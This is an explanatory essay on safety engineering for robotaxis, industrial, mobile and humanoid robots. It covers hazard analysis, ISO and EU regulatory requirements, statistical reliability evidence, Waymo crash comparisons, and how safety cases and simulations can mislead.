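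The hazard search used an adapted form of the hazard and operability study (Hazop), a method from industrial safety. Engineers take each flow of data and ask what happens if it is missing, late or wrong. In the security-informed version, they also ask whether somebody could cause the deviation deliberately. One entry in the golf cart analysis was a missing camera image, which could result from a hardware failure or from a person tampering with the lens. Either could make the cart stop needlessly. A single row of the analysis covered both causes and listed the same cross-check and diagnostics as remedies.

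The researchers assumed a skilled attacker with expert knowledge of the cart, because anyone could buy one and practise on it. The assumption may be a little pessimistic for a robotaxi that only its operator owns, but former employees and suppliers also know how it works.

The small trial covered only the hazard-search step, on a research vehicle not built to automotive standards, and it did not measure whether a joint analysis finds more dangers than two separate ones. Bloomfield and colleagues also expected PAS 11281, the British guidance behind their method, to be challenging for industry.

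They recommend repeating the analysis when engineers change a safety-related component or learn of a new threat. They are also wary of building the functions first and adding security later. A stronger password is easy to add to a finished taxi, but separating its brakes from its outside connections may require new wiring and computers, and then another round of safety tests.

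## Applying the requirements to industrial, mobile and humanoid robots

Most industrial robots work behind a fence, so their makers avoid nearly every problem that a driverless taxi poses. A fenced welding arm doesn't have to recognise people or predict where they will walk, because it stops when somebody opens the gate. A collaborative arm works without a fence, and a mobile robot also moves around. A humanoid does both, but unlike the other two, it can't be made safe by switching it off.

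### The gate and its performance level

The safety of a fenced robot arm depends largely on stopping the arm when the gate opens. A switch on the gate signals a safety controller, which cuts power to the motors, and brakes hold the arm still. A technician who has to work inside the fence while the arm has power holds down an enabling switch, and the arm then moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second.

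ISO 13849, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, sets out how reliable a safety function must be. Engineers consider whether an injury could be permanent or fatal, whether people are often exposed to the danger, and whether they could avoid it. The answers determine the required performance level, from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range of rates of dangerous failure, meaning failure that leaves people without the function's protection.

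| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Typical situation |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | Slight injury, rare exposure, avoidable |
| b | 3 × 10^-6 to 10^-5 | Slight injury, with either frequent exposure or little chance to avoid it |
| c | 10^-6 to 3 × 10^-6 | Slight injury with both, or serious injury with neither |
| d | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | Serious injury, with either frequent exposure or little chance to avoid it |
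| e | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | Serious injury, frequent exposure, little chance to avoid it |

The possibility of avoiding harm plays the same role here as controllability does in ISO 26262. If people cannot get out of the way, the required level always rises by one. The factory robot could crush someone against a wall, and workers use its aisle all day, but they can usually step aside, so the function that stops the robot needs level d. If the aisle were too narrow for that, the function would need level e.

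If 1,000 robots each run for 6,000 hours a year and their stopping functions only just meet level d, about six of those functions will fail dangerously every year. Such a failure hurts someone only if they get in the robot's way before a test or self-check detects it.

### Taking away the fence

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2011 edition required performance level d for nearly all of a robot's safety functions, with a structure in which no single fault disables the function. The 2025 edition sets requirements function by function, distinguishes small, slow robots from the rest, and adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety.

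According to Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 humanoid safety standards*, the new edition also incorporates ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification on robots that work beside people, and refers to "collaborative applications" instead of "cobots". The change of term makes sense because the safety of an arm depends on its task. For example, a light arm may be harmless with a foam gripper but is dangerous when holding a knife.

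Without a fence, the robot can stop before a person reaches it. The distance this takes includes the person's walking as well as the robot's own travel. If the person walks at speed w and the robot moves at speed v, reacts after t seconds and brakes at b, the minimum separation is

S = w(t + v/b) + vt + v²/(2b).

The first term is how far the person walks until the robot stands still. The other two are the robot's travel before and during braking. With walking at 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², a robot moving at 1 m/s needs

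S = 1.6 × 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.25 ≈ 1.3 metres.

| Robot speed | Person walks | Robot travels | Separation before allowances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.36 m | 0.04 m | 0.4 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.96 m | 0.35 m | 1.3 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.36 m | 0.71 m | 2.1 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.76 m | 1.20 m | 3.0 m |

Engineers then add allowances for measurement errors and for how far a hand can reach past the sensor's boundary before it is detected. An outstretched arm alone can add most of a metre. Better brakes shorten the robot's stopping distance and also leave the person less time to walk towards it. Doubling the deceleration to 4 m/s² cuts the required separation at 2 m/s from 3.0 to 1.7 metres.

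A robot that hands parts to a worker cannot keep such distances. Its designers instead have to make contact tolerable, by limiting the force with which it can hit or squeeze somebody. ISO/TS 15066 permits up to 280 newtons for a brief blow to the chest and half as much if the robot pins the person against something. In its simplified model, the chest acts as a spring of stiffness k. The spring absorbs the energy of the impact, so the highest permitted speed is

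v = F / √(μk), with μ = mM / (m + M),

where m is the mass of the person's upper body and M the effective moving mass of the robot. With m at 40 kilograms and k at 25,000 newtons per metre, an arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms may move at about 0.6 m/s.

### A robot that moves through the building

By the same formula, the 300-kilogram factory robot could move at only 0.3 m/s, a fifth of its working speed. This makes limiting contact force impractical, so the robot must instead detect people and stop. The zone its laser scanner monitors grows with its speed, and at 1.5 m/s would have to reach 2.1 metres plus allowances.

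A robot with a zone this large would stop whenever someone walked towards it in the aisle. If the site owner can rely on workers not to walk into a moving robot, the zone only has to cover the robot's own travel, which is 0.7 metres before allowances. The smaller zone would interrupt the delivery of parts less often, but it makes workers partly responsible for avoiding collisions, and a visitor or someone carrying a tall box may fail to keep clear. Harder braking would shrink the zone without relying on anyone, but it could throw the load off the robot.

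Mounting an arm on a mobile base creates hazards that neither machine had alone, since the arm may reach beyond the area the base's scanner covers. The standards for the two machines also developed separately. BSI, Britain's standards body, notes that ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, while ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of mobility. ISO has a working draft for other industrial mobile robots. Until it is finished, whoever combines an arm with a base must assess the whole machine from first principles.

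The mobile robot has one great advantage over the taxi because it can cut its own power and stand still on its wheels when its computer, scanner or radio link fails.

### Cutting the power makes a humanoid fall

A humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If a 70-kilogram humanoid 1.7 metres tall toppled like a stiff pole, it would release about 580 joules, more than the kinetic energy of the moving factory robot, and its head would strike the floor at about 7 m/s. A real humanoid would partly crumple at the knees and hips, which softens the fall but makes its direction harder to predict. The classic emergency stop, which cuts the power at once, can therefore cause an accident by making the robot fall.

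IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, allows alternatives to cutting power immediately. A machine can stop under control and then cut its power, or it can stop and keep the power on. The standard does not accept the second option as an emergency stop, so a humanoid that freezes on its feet with the power on would not qualify, but one that crouches or kneels before switching off might.

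| Response to a stop command | What must still work | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power at once | Nothing | The robot falls on somebody |
| Stand still under power | Balance control, sensors, motors, battery | A later fault makes it fall; its hands may still trap a person |
| Crouch, then cut the power | The same equipment for a few seconds | A fault during the crouch; no room to crouch on stairs |
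| Cut the power with nobody in reach | A dependable way to detect people | The robot damages itself or its load |

The humanoid needs working balance control to crouch after a fault, so parts of it have to be fail-operational, like the taxi's steering. A second computer and battery can help, but the robot may be unable to crouch if a knee motor breaks. It still needs a control that cuts power immediately, for instance if its battery catches fire while it is already lying down.

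Keeping people out of reach is simpler, but it takes space. For a humanoid walking at 1 m/s, the separation formula gives a distance of 1.3 metres. Adding the robot's height, in case it falls towards the person after stopping, increases this to about 3.0 metres. At that distance the robot cannot hand anyone a tool, which is one of the jobs its human shape is supposed to suit.

Balance then becomes a safety function. If a humanoid falls once per 1,000 hours and somebody is within reach 1% of the time, it falls near a person 10^-5 times per hour. That is ten times the highest failure rate allowed at level d. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found growing interest in controllers that cope with falls and hardware failures. Most of the work concerned physical safety, and far less dealt with cyber security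 or standards.

### A standard due in 2028

The missing standard leaves a serious gap because most existing standards assume that robots are fixed in place or stable without power, as the engineering association IEEE (2025) points out. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. ISO defines its subject as industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. This includes two-legged and four-legged robots and balancing robots on wheels. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade group, explained in February 2026 that the committee chose the danger of falling as the common feature because the industry could not agree on a definition of a humanoid (ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*).

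The document had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026, so national members were commenting on it and it could still change substantially. Franklin gave May 2028 as the target for publication and called the 36-month schedule fast for a standard. More than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, written by a supplier that belongs to the working group, describes an effort to specify safe outcomes and leave the technical means to manufacturers. This approach allows new control methods, but manufacturers have to determine for themselves what makes a crouch dependable.

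Even the finished document will have a narrow scope. It applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so a humanoid in a shop or a home will need another standard, such as ISO 13482 for service robots. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. If a company steers its humanoid remotely at first and later automates the walking through a software update, that update would bring the robot into scope. Part 2, on installing these robots for particular jobs, will follow separately.

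### European law from January 2027

Before 2028, European manufacturers will have to comply with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006. It covers factory robots and humanoids but not driverless taxis, which fall under vehicle law. Manufacturers must first eliminate hazards where they can, then add protective measures, and warn users only about the risks that remain.

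The regulation adds duties for machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Even while learning, the machine may not change its own settings in ways that could create a hazard. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how the machine's behaviour could foreseeably evolve. Software-based safety systems must also record data on their safety decisions, and these records must be kept for a year.

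Protection against corruption, meaning altered software or data, is a separate duty that also applies to ordinary machines. Connecting another device must not create a dangerous situation. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidents and tampering, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties. Losing a wireless connection must not lead to danger, so a humanoid that went limp whenever it lost its link would not comply.

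Autonomous mobile machinery must either work in an enclosed zone or detect people and obstacles near it. It also needs a supervisory function that sends information and alerts to a person at a distance. This person may stop or restart the machine or send it to a safe position, but cannot drive it. The machine must not run while the function is inactive. A factory robot can comply by stopping when the connection drops, but a similar rule for driverless taxis would risk a mass stoppage like the one in Wuhan.

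The regulation also requires manufacturers to obtain an independent assessment if a safety function relies on machine learning with self-evolving behaviour. But it contains no explicit technical definition of that term, according to the testing company Intertek (2025). The obvious reading is a system that keeps learning after delivery. Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* warns that a model with fixed parameters may also count if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. A person detector that never changes after delivery might then need outside assessment. Intertek sells such services, so it has a commercial interest in the broad reading, but a manufacturer who assumes the narrow one risks having to repeat the work.

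IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that four industry associations wanted the cyber security rules postponed until 11 December 2027 and the assessment of learned safety functions postponed by at least 24 months. They argued that the supporting standards would arrive too late. The European Trade Union Confederation replied that outside assessment is crucial for machines with learned safety functions and that companies already knew about the dangers of remote access. In March 2026 the associations published a second paper, which left out the request to postpone the assessment of learned safety functions. It put the cost of compliance at more than a million euros per machine platform.

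The new law's start date has nevertheless held since an early correction moved it from 14 to 20 January 2027 (table by IBF Solutions). *Robots humanoïdes* (Le Fil Robotique, 2026) confirmed the later date on 21 September. It also reports that, according to a guide, none of five planned ISO texts on humanoids and legged robots had been published. If ISO 25785-1 appears on schedule, makers of humanoids will have spent about 16 months under the new law without it.

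Parliament and governments passed an amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that removed machinery from the part of the EU's AI Act whose detailed high-risk requirements apply directly. The European Commission must transfer those requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The requirements include quality management and reporting serious incidents.

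Critics see a gap of two years. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* imagines a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. It argues that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's duties. This is slightly overstated, since the regulation requires records and outside assessment for some learned safety functions. But manufacturers must keep these records only to prove compliance to the authorities, so the regulation gives an injured worker or a safety representative no right to see them.

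### Can a learned controller be the safety function?

Developers increasingly want one large model to run the whole robot, much as in end-to-end driving. Such a model is attractive for humanoids because it can take an instruction such as "put the cups on the shelf" and attempt a task that nobody programmed individually. There is disagreement over whether the same model should also be allowed to handle the job of keeping people safe.

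One argument for a separate, conventional safety function is that learned detectors miss people too often. Suppose people approach the factory robot ten times an hour and every missed person gets hurt. To stay below 10^-6 misses per hour, the upper limit of level d, the robot must miss fewer than one person in 10 million. A learned detector that missed one in 1,000, the best figure that Adler and Klaes gave for common classifiers in 2022, would miss a person 10^-2 times per hour, 10,000 times too often. If a separate scanner monitored the controller at run time, the controller could steer at somebody every hour and people would be hurt only when the scanner failed.

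This comparison treats level d as a limit on all errors, which is stricter than the standards require. Adler and Klaes point out that functional safety standards apply their probability targets only to random hardware faults. The standards classify every software fault as systematic and prescribe development methods meant to prevent it. Engineers can measure a learned detector's error rate, but the standards provide no way to use it.

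Adler and Klaes also give the strongest reason for letting learned software perform some protective functions. A conventional protective function can usually only stop the robot. A learned one could predict where a cyclist in a factory yard will ride and steer the robot around them, so the robot would work faster and stop less often. They warn that excluding such functions could keep machines that would make work safer off the market. Scanners also cannot detect many hazards of the task itself. A scanner that can stop a robot from walking into a person cannot detect that the robot is about to hand over a knife blade-first.

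Evasion requires far more proof than stopping, because it works only if the robot's assumptions about people's speed, direction and visibility hold. Muñoz Gutiérrez and Steinbauer-Wagner (2022), in *The Need for a Meta-Architecture for Robot Autonomy*, argue that the cost of guaranteeing dependability rises with a robot's autonomy. They propose generating robot software from formal models, so that engineers can prove properties of its behaviour as well as test it. This could suit the logic that selects tasks, but it can't fully cover physical interaction with people, because nobody has a complete formal description of human actions such as reaching across a table.

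Recent evidence is thin but mostly favours the separate safety function. In February 2026 Mantis Robotics (2026) announced a fenceless robot arm certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849, with all its safety features at performance level d. The arm can move at up to 10 m/s and slows when range sensors detect something nearby. The company advertises "Physical AI", but according to its announcement the protection comes from dedicated proximity detection, and no learned model is identified among the certified functions. The announcement is a press release without failure data, and it covers only an arm fixed to the floor. ISO's robotics committee has also set up a group on data sets for humanoids, which Franklin expects to address the safety and reliability of their AI. The group's work has only begun, but it may eventually support learned safety functions.

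Humanoids are the hardest case because they need active control to stop without falling. A separate safety controller can command a crouch, but some program must carry it out from whatever posture the learned controller has put the robot in, such as mid-stride while holding a box. If a conventional program can do this from every posture in a defined set, designers can restrict the learned controller to that set. If only the learned controller can do it, that controller becomes part of the safety function. Showing by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than once in a million hours would then take about three million hours without a failure, and the testing would have to start again whenever the model was retrained. A buyer who needs two arms at shelf height can avoid the problem by mounting them on a wide wheeled base, which stays upright when the power fails.

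## Showing that the requirements are met

If a supervisor catches 99% of dangerous errors, the taxi's driving system is allowed a dangerous error rate of 10^-5 per hour. Checking that rate takes about 300,000 hours of driving, which 4,000 taxis cover in just over a week if each drives ten hours a day. Without the supervisor, the limit falls to 10^-7 per hour, and the same fleet needs two years to check it. Each tenfold reduction in the permitted rate requires ten times as much driving, so a developer soon lacks enough cars and time and needs other kinds of evidence.

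### Thirty million hours without serious harm

The required driving time follows from the formula for reliability. If the taxi causes serious harm at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of driving n hours without doing so is e^(−λn). After n such hours, the developer can reject any rate that would have made this record less than 5% likely. The highest remaining rate satisfies

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

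Showing by testing that serious events occur at a rate of no more than 10^-7 per hour takes 30 million hours, or 900 million miles at 30 miles per hour, if no serious event occurs during the test. Each one that does occur increases the amount of testing required.

| Serious events during the test | Hours needed to support 10^-7 | Time for 4,000 taxis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million | 2.1 years |
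| 1 | 47 million | 3.2 years |
| 3 | 78 million | 5.3 years |
| 10 | 170 million | 11.6 years |

Even a taxi that meets the target will often fail the two-year test. If its true rate is exactly 10^-7 per hour, it will cause an average of three serious events in 30 million hours and has only a 5% chance of causing none. A taxi ten times safer has a 74% chance of causing none.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND made the same calculation for deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show they were no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. The illustrative taxi needs more than three times as many miles because it is allowed to cause serious harm only once in 300 million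 miles.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA had reached a similar conclusion about flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to correct each error found in testing and extrapolate the improvement, but nobody can check whether the trend continues down to such low failure rates. The other is to run several separately written programs and multiply their failure rates, which works only if the programs fail independently. Testing for independence takes as long as testing the whole system.

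Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a statistical test must also sample conditions in the proportions in which they will occur in service, and that somebody must judge every result correctly. For example, if failures are more common in night-time rain and test cars spend half as much of their time in it as the taxis will, the measured failure rate will be too low, however many hours the cars drive.

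### What engineers already know about the system

So far the calculation treats the taxi as a black box, using only its operating record and not its internal workings. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that, on this basis, a taxi that has run for n hours without a failure has about a 50% chance of running another n hours without one. This follows if every failure rate seems equally plausible at the start, because the chance of t further hours without failure is then n/(n + t).

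Engineers who have examined a system's design know more than that. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way of combining this knowledge with test results. Let p be the engineers' confidence that the system contains no dangerous faults. If it does contain some, they cause failures at an unknown rate λ. The chance of t further hours without failure is

[p + (1 − p)e^(−λ(n + t))] / [p + (1 − p)e^(−λn)].

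The method is conservative because it uses whichever λ makes this chance smallest.

| Confidence before testing that there are no faults | Chance of another n hours without failure | Chance of another 10n hours |
|---|---|---|
| No prior information | 50% | 9% |
| 50% | 83% or more | 60% or more |
| 95% | 99% or more | 96% or more |

In the last row, most of the reassurance comes from the examination, because a prior confidence of 95% means the chance of failure-free service is at least 95% before any testing. If the engineers were too optimistic and only 50% confidence was justified, the same tests would support a much weaker prediction. The method saves a great deal of driving, but it requires a justification for the prior confidence p.

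They can do this best for conventional parts, such as the steering computer or a simple run-time monitor. The factory robot's stopping function is similar, and engineers can also test it every day by stepping in front of the scanner. A high value of p would be hard to defend for the taxi's learned planner, because nobody can examine it in the same way.

A developer can also start with a small fleet and expand it as evidence accumulates, which is called bootstrapping. Given strong prior confidence, about 3,650 hours of failure-free testing would support a first year in which ten taxis drive 36,500 hours. If that year passes without a failure, it can support ten times as many hours in the next.

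Koopman has criticised bootstrapping that rests only on tests and accumulated mileage, though he accepts it when there is justified confidence beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the first users face a higher estimated risk than later ones, but argue that this is ethical because the risk is tolerable from the start. For a taxi, the argument also has to cover pedestrians, who face the early risk without choosing to ride.

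### After a software update

Test mileage is evidence about the software version that drove those miles. If the developer updates the 4,000 taxis every two months, each version drives about 2.4 million hours. Driving that long without serious harm supports only the claim that the version's rate is below 3/2,400,000, or 1.25 × 10^-6 per hour. This limit is more than 12 times the target, even if the fleet has driven for years without a serious event.

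The developer can argue that most of the earlier evidence still applies, which is easier to show for a new font on the passenger screen than for a retrained pedestrian detector. Even a small doubt matters at these rates. If an update to a taxi that just meets the target has a 1% chance of raising its rate to 10^-5 per hour, the expected rate is

0.99 × 10^-7 + 0.01 × 10^-5 ≈ 2 × 10^-7 per hour,

or twice the budget.

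Freezing the software would keep the existing statistical evidence valid but leave known faults in place. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps operating in the meantime. The developer therefore has good reason to update the taxis, but must show for each update which old evidence still applies.

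### Driverless fleets compared with human drivers

Waymo has by far the largest published record of driving without anyone at the wheel. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, covers 56.7 million miles. They sorted crashes into 11 types and calculated human crash rates from police-reported crashes and state mileage figures. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer crashes with a reported injury than the human benchmark. ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections* gives the confidence interval as 87% to 99%.

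The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published an outside analysis in July 2026. It first had to make the companies' crash reports comparable with those for human drivers, because companies had to report even a car scraping its underside on a driveway, while human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents from the reports that several companies had filed with NHTSA, then judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police.

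Waymo cars driving without a supervisor were involved in 64 of those crashes over about 50 million miles. Their crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same cities, and their rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. Collision Repair Mag adds that the human figures come from 900,509 crashes and exclude freeways, where Waymo did not operate without a driver at the time.

Waymo's later figures cover many more miles, with a total of 170.7 million by December 2025 (Chowdhry, 2026, *Waymo*). EVwire reports an update for March 2026 with more than 220 million miles and 45 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had. Combined with the update's headline reduction of 94%, this implies about three such crashes, compared with 48 expected from the human benchmark.

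| Analysis | Who did it | Driverless miles | Fewer crashes than human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed study, 2025 | Waymo | 56.7 million | 96%, injuries at intersections | 87–99% |
| IIHS, July 2026 | Insurers' institute | About 50 million | 68%, all police-reportable crashes | About 60–76%, calculated from 64 crashes |
| Safety update, March 2026 | Waymo | Over 220 million | 94%, serious injury or worse | About 82–99%, calculated from three crashes |

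The two calculated intervals allow only for chance in Waymo's crashes, so a biased benchmark could shift either result further.

Even this record is too short to test the illustrative taxi's target. At 30 miles per hour, 220 million miles take 7.3 million hours, about a quarter of what the test requires if no serious events occur. Three events in that time support only the claim that the rate is below about 10^-6 per hour, which is ten times the taxi's limit. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because other drivers may have caused some of its three crashes. At the current pace of 4 million miles a week, its cars would need more than another three years to reach 900 million miles, the distance required with no serious events.

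### Objections to the comparison

The human benchmark may be too easy to beat, since it includes drunk and exhausted drivers. If removing them cut human injury crashes by 30%, an advantage of 81% would shrink to 73%, which is still large. Reporting differences are harder to correct, because the IIHS researchers had to guess what an ordinary driver would have done. Airbag deployments require less guesswork, and EVwire reports an 82% reduction in them. But these calculations do not show that the cars match a competent and careful driver in each situation, as the UN rules require.

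Waymo also chooses where and when its cars drive. If its streets and hours were half as dangerous as the benchmark, the 81% reduction would fall to 62%. They would have to be about a fifth as dangerous to explain the whole difference. A real advantage is therefore likely in the cities studied, but the result doesn't transfer to motorways or to a city with snow. IIHS found large differences even between Waymo's cities, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin. The Austin figure means little, because human drivers would average only about two crashes over the 555,000 miles driven there.

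Waymo's authorship is a reasonable concern because the company profits from a good result. The peer reviewers could check its methods, and IIHS still found a large reduction when it started from the original crash reports. However, IIHS analysed mostly the same miles as the 2025 study, so it confirms the analysis but does not add a second driving record. It also relied on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies publish none, so IIHS could count Cruise's 50 police-reportable crashes and Zoox's ten but could not calculate a rate for either. Waymo's results therefore do not support claims about another company's taxis.

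The data contain too few deaths to judge fatal crashes separately. At the US average of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, 220 million miles of human driving would involve two or three deaths. A fleet twice as safe might have one, but chance alone could easily produce the same difference. Serious injuries are more common and often happen in similar crashes, so the reduction in them is encouraging. It would be misleading only if the cars avoided ordinary collisions but failed in rare, especially deadly ones, which remains possible.

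Injuries to vulnerable road users are another useful check, because total injuries can fall while injuries to pedestrians rise. Waymo reports 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 85% fewer with cyclists. If these figures are right, the improvement extends to pedestrians.

All this evidence concerns safety. It reflects reliability only indirectly, since a car that breaks down and blocks an ambulance without hitting anything does not count as a crash. It does not cover security at all, because a flaw that nobody has exploited does not appear in crash records.

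### One claim in a safety case

A safety case brings these kinds of evidence together. Its writers start with a broad claim, such as "the taxi is safe enough to carry passengers in this part of the city", and keep dividing it into smaller claims until tests, measurements or design analysis can support them directly. They also have to explain why the smaller claims together establish the larger one.

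The developer could claim that the rate at which the illustrative taxi seriously injures people who step into its lane is at most 10^-8 per hour. The developer might divide this claim as follows.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| This happens at most once in 100 hours | Recordings from the service area | A new route past a school |
| The detector fails in at most one encounter in 1,000 | 3,000 staged encounters without a failure | Real pedestrians who behave or dress differently |
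| The separate checker misses at most one in 1,000 of the people the detector missed | Recordings of scenes that defeated the detector; simulation | Scenes that are difficult for both |
| Once either system reacts, the taxi stops in time | Braking tests on wet and dry roads with worn tyres | Ice |

If braking always works, the result is

10^-2 × 10^-3 × 10^-3 = 10^-8 per hour.

The claim about the checker is the hardest to support. Testing it directly would require 3,000 encounters in which the detector had failed, which would take about 3 million encounters in total, or 300 million hours on the road. If the checker misses one in 20 of the people the detector misses, the rate rises to 5 × 10^-7 per hour, five times the budget for the whole taxi. Dividing the claim doesn't remove this uncertainty, but it shows an assessor which part of the argument to examine.

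Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that a case describe the system and its surroundings, establish how trustworthy the system needs to be, and justify its first use. The case should also explain why the system will remain trustworthy when its surroundings change, parts fail or attackers find new methods. They want more emphasis on the reasoning that connects evidence to claims, because even many test reports can leave that connection unclear.

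UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, lists topics that a safety case should cover, including maintenance and people who interact with the vehicle from outside. The standard sets no numerical risk target and doesn't require particular sensors, so developers can follow it with very different designs. It also requires independent assessment. Following UL 4600 makes a developer less likely to overlook a topic, but the evidence on each topic can still be weak.

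### What makes a simulation credible

Simulation can test a vehicle in encounters that are too rare to wait for on real roads. For example, a developer can simulate a driverless taxi encountering a pedestrian a million times, varying the light, the pedestrian's speed and the position of a parked van. The developer can then multiply the taxi's failure rate in these encounters by how often they happen on real streets to estimate how often it would fail there. Even a million simulated miles are almost no evidence of safety if the road is empty or the simulated detector always locates everyone correctly.

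Engineers usually begin by repeating some of the simulated scenarios on a test track. They match the starting speeds and the movements of the other vehicles, then compare quantities such as the distance at which the taxi begins to brake. If the results agree in dry weather at 30 and 50 km/h, they have some evidence that the simulation is accurate within that range. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) notes that under UN guidelines, developers should justify any use of a simulation beyond the scenarios in which they compared it with reality. Even if the results agree, the engineers may have chosen the wrong scenarios, or the program judging the results may have used the wrong criteria.

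Which simplifications are acceptable in a virtual test depends on the claim being tested. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* describes a virtual-testing procedure of Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, that allows idealised perception. This can be sensible for testing how well a car steers around an obstacle it has already detected, but it does not test whether a real camera would detect a man in a dark coat.

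Small errors can also add up when several models are combined. The illustrative taxi has about 7 metres to spare when somebody steps out 30 metres ahead. Suppose the camera model detects the person 0.2 seconds too early, which saves 2.8 metres at 50 km/h. If the brake and tyre models each make the stopping distance another 2 metres too short, the simulated taxi stops 6.8 metres earlier than the real one would. Each error might seem acceptable to the team responsible for that model, but together they use up nearly the whole margin.

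*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) compares five ways of assessing credibility, including those of NASA and the European Commission, and finds that all were written for single models. It also describes the European rules as general and qualitative, better suited to certification than to scientific checking. Extending the five methods to a simulation assembled from several models remains unsolved, so a developer should compare the complete simulation with the complete car, as well as checking the simulation's parts.

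Bloomfield and colleagues add that the simulation software needs checking too, and that engineers must justify any changes they made to the driving system to run it in simulation. For instance, if they removed a half-second processing delay to speed up the tests, the simulated taxi would brake 7 metres earlier than the real one.

### Audits and tests under the UN rules

The UN's two instruments on automated driving, GTR 26 and R185, combine several kinds of evidence because each has a different weakness. GlobalAutoRegs lists a safety management system, a safety case, tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitoring after launch. UN News reports that the management system must be audited and that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

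For the pedestrian at dusk, auditors would check whether the company reliably turns a near miss into a new requirement and a new test. Testers would simulate thousands of variations of the scene, then stage a few of them on a track with a dummy to test the real cameras and brakes. Trials in traffic would expose the taxi to situations nobody had staged. None of these methods is enough alone, since a careful company can still misunderstand a hazard, and a car can pass every staged test because its developers prepared it for those tests.

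Putting less weight on pass-or-fail tests suits a technology whose designs differ widely, and makes it harder to pass by training for a known test. But it leaves much to the approval authority's judgement. Two authorities could read the same argument about the checker and disagree on whether a few hundred difficult recordings are enough.

A guidance document should reduce such differences, although it creates no new obligations. The vote on it is due in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). R185 could enter into force at the end of January, so the first applicants may have to prepare their evidence before governments agree on how to interpret the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a European Commission paper for the UN group's October meeting lists how to test whether a safety case is suitable among the points that need more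 work. In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety cases and on verification.

### How a safety case can mislead

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The Nimrod had a recent safety case, but it missed serious design flaws and left about 40% of the identified hazards open, according to *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave. Many of those involved treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft type that had flown for over 30 years must be safe.

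People who already believe a conclusion tend to collect evidence for it and explain away the rest. This could happen at a robotaxi developer with a good crash record, and repeated testing makes it especially easy. Suppose a detector fails in one encounter in 1,000, and passing a test requires 3,000 staged encounters without a failure. The detector has a 5% chance of passing. If, after each failed attempt, the team makes an adjustment that doesn't affect the failure rate and tries again, the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is 40%. A safety case that includes only the successful attempt gives a false impression of the detector's reliability, even though the reported result is true.

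A safety case can also omit a serious hazard even if all its arguments are sound. The developer might show convincingly that pulling over after a collision is safer than blocking the road, without considering that somebody could be trapped under the car. Cruise's software had this gap in 2023. More tests of the pulling-over manoeuvre would not have revealed it, because they would all have been based on the same incomplete list of hazards.

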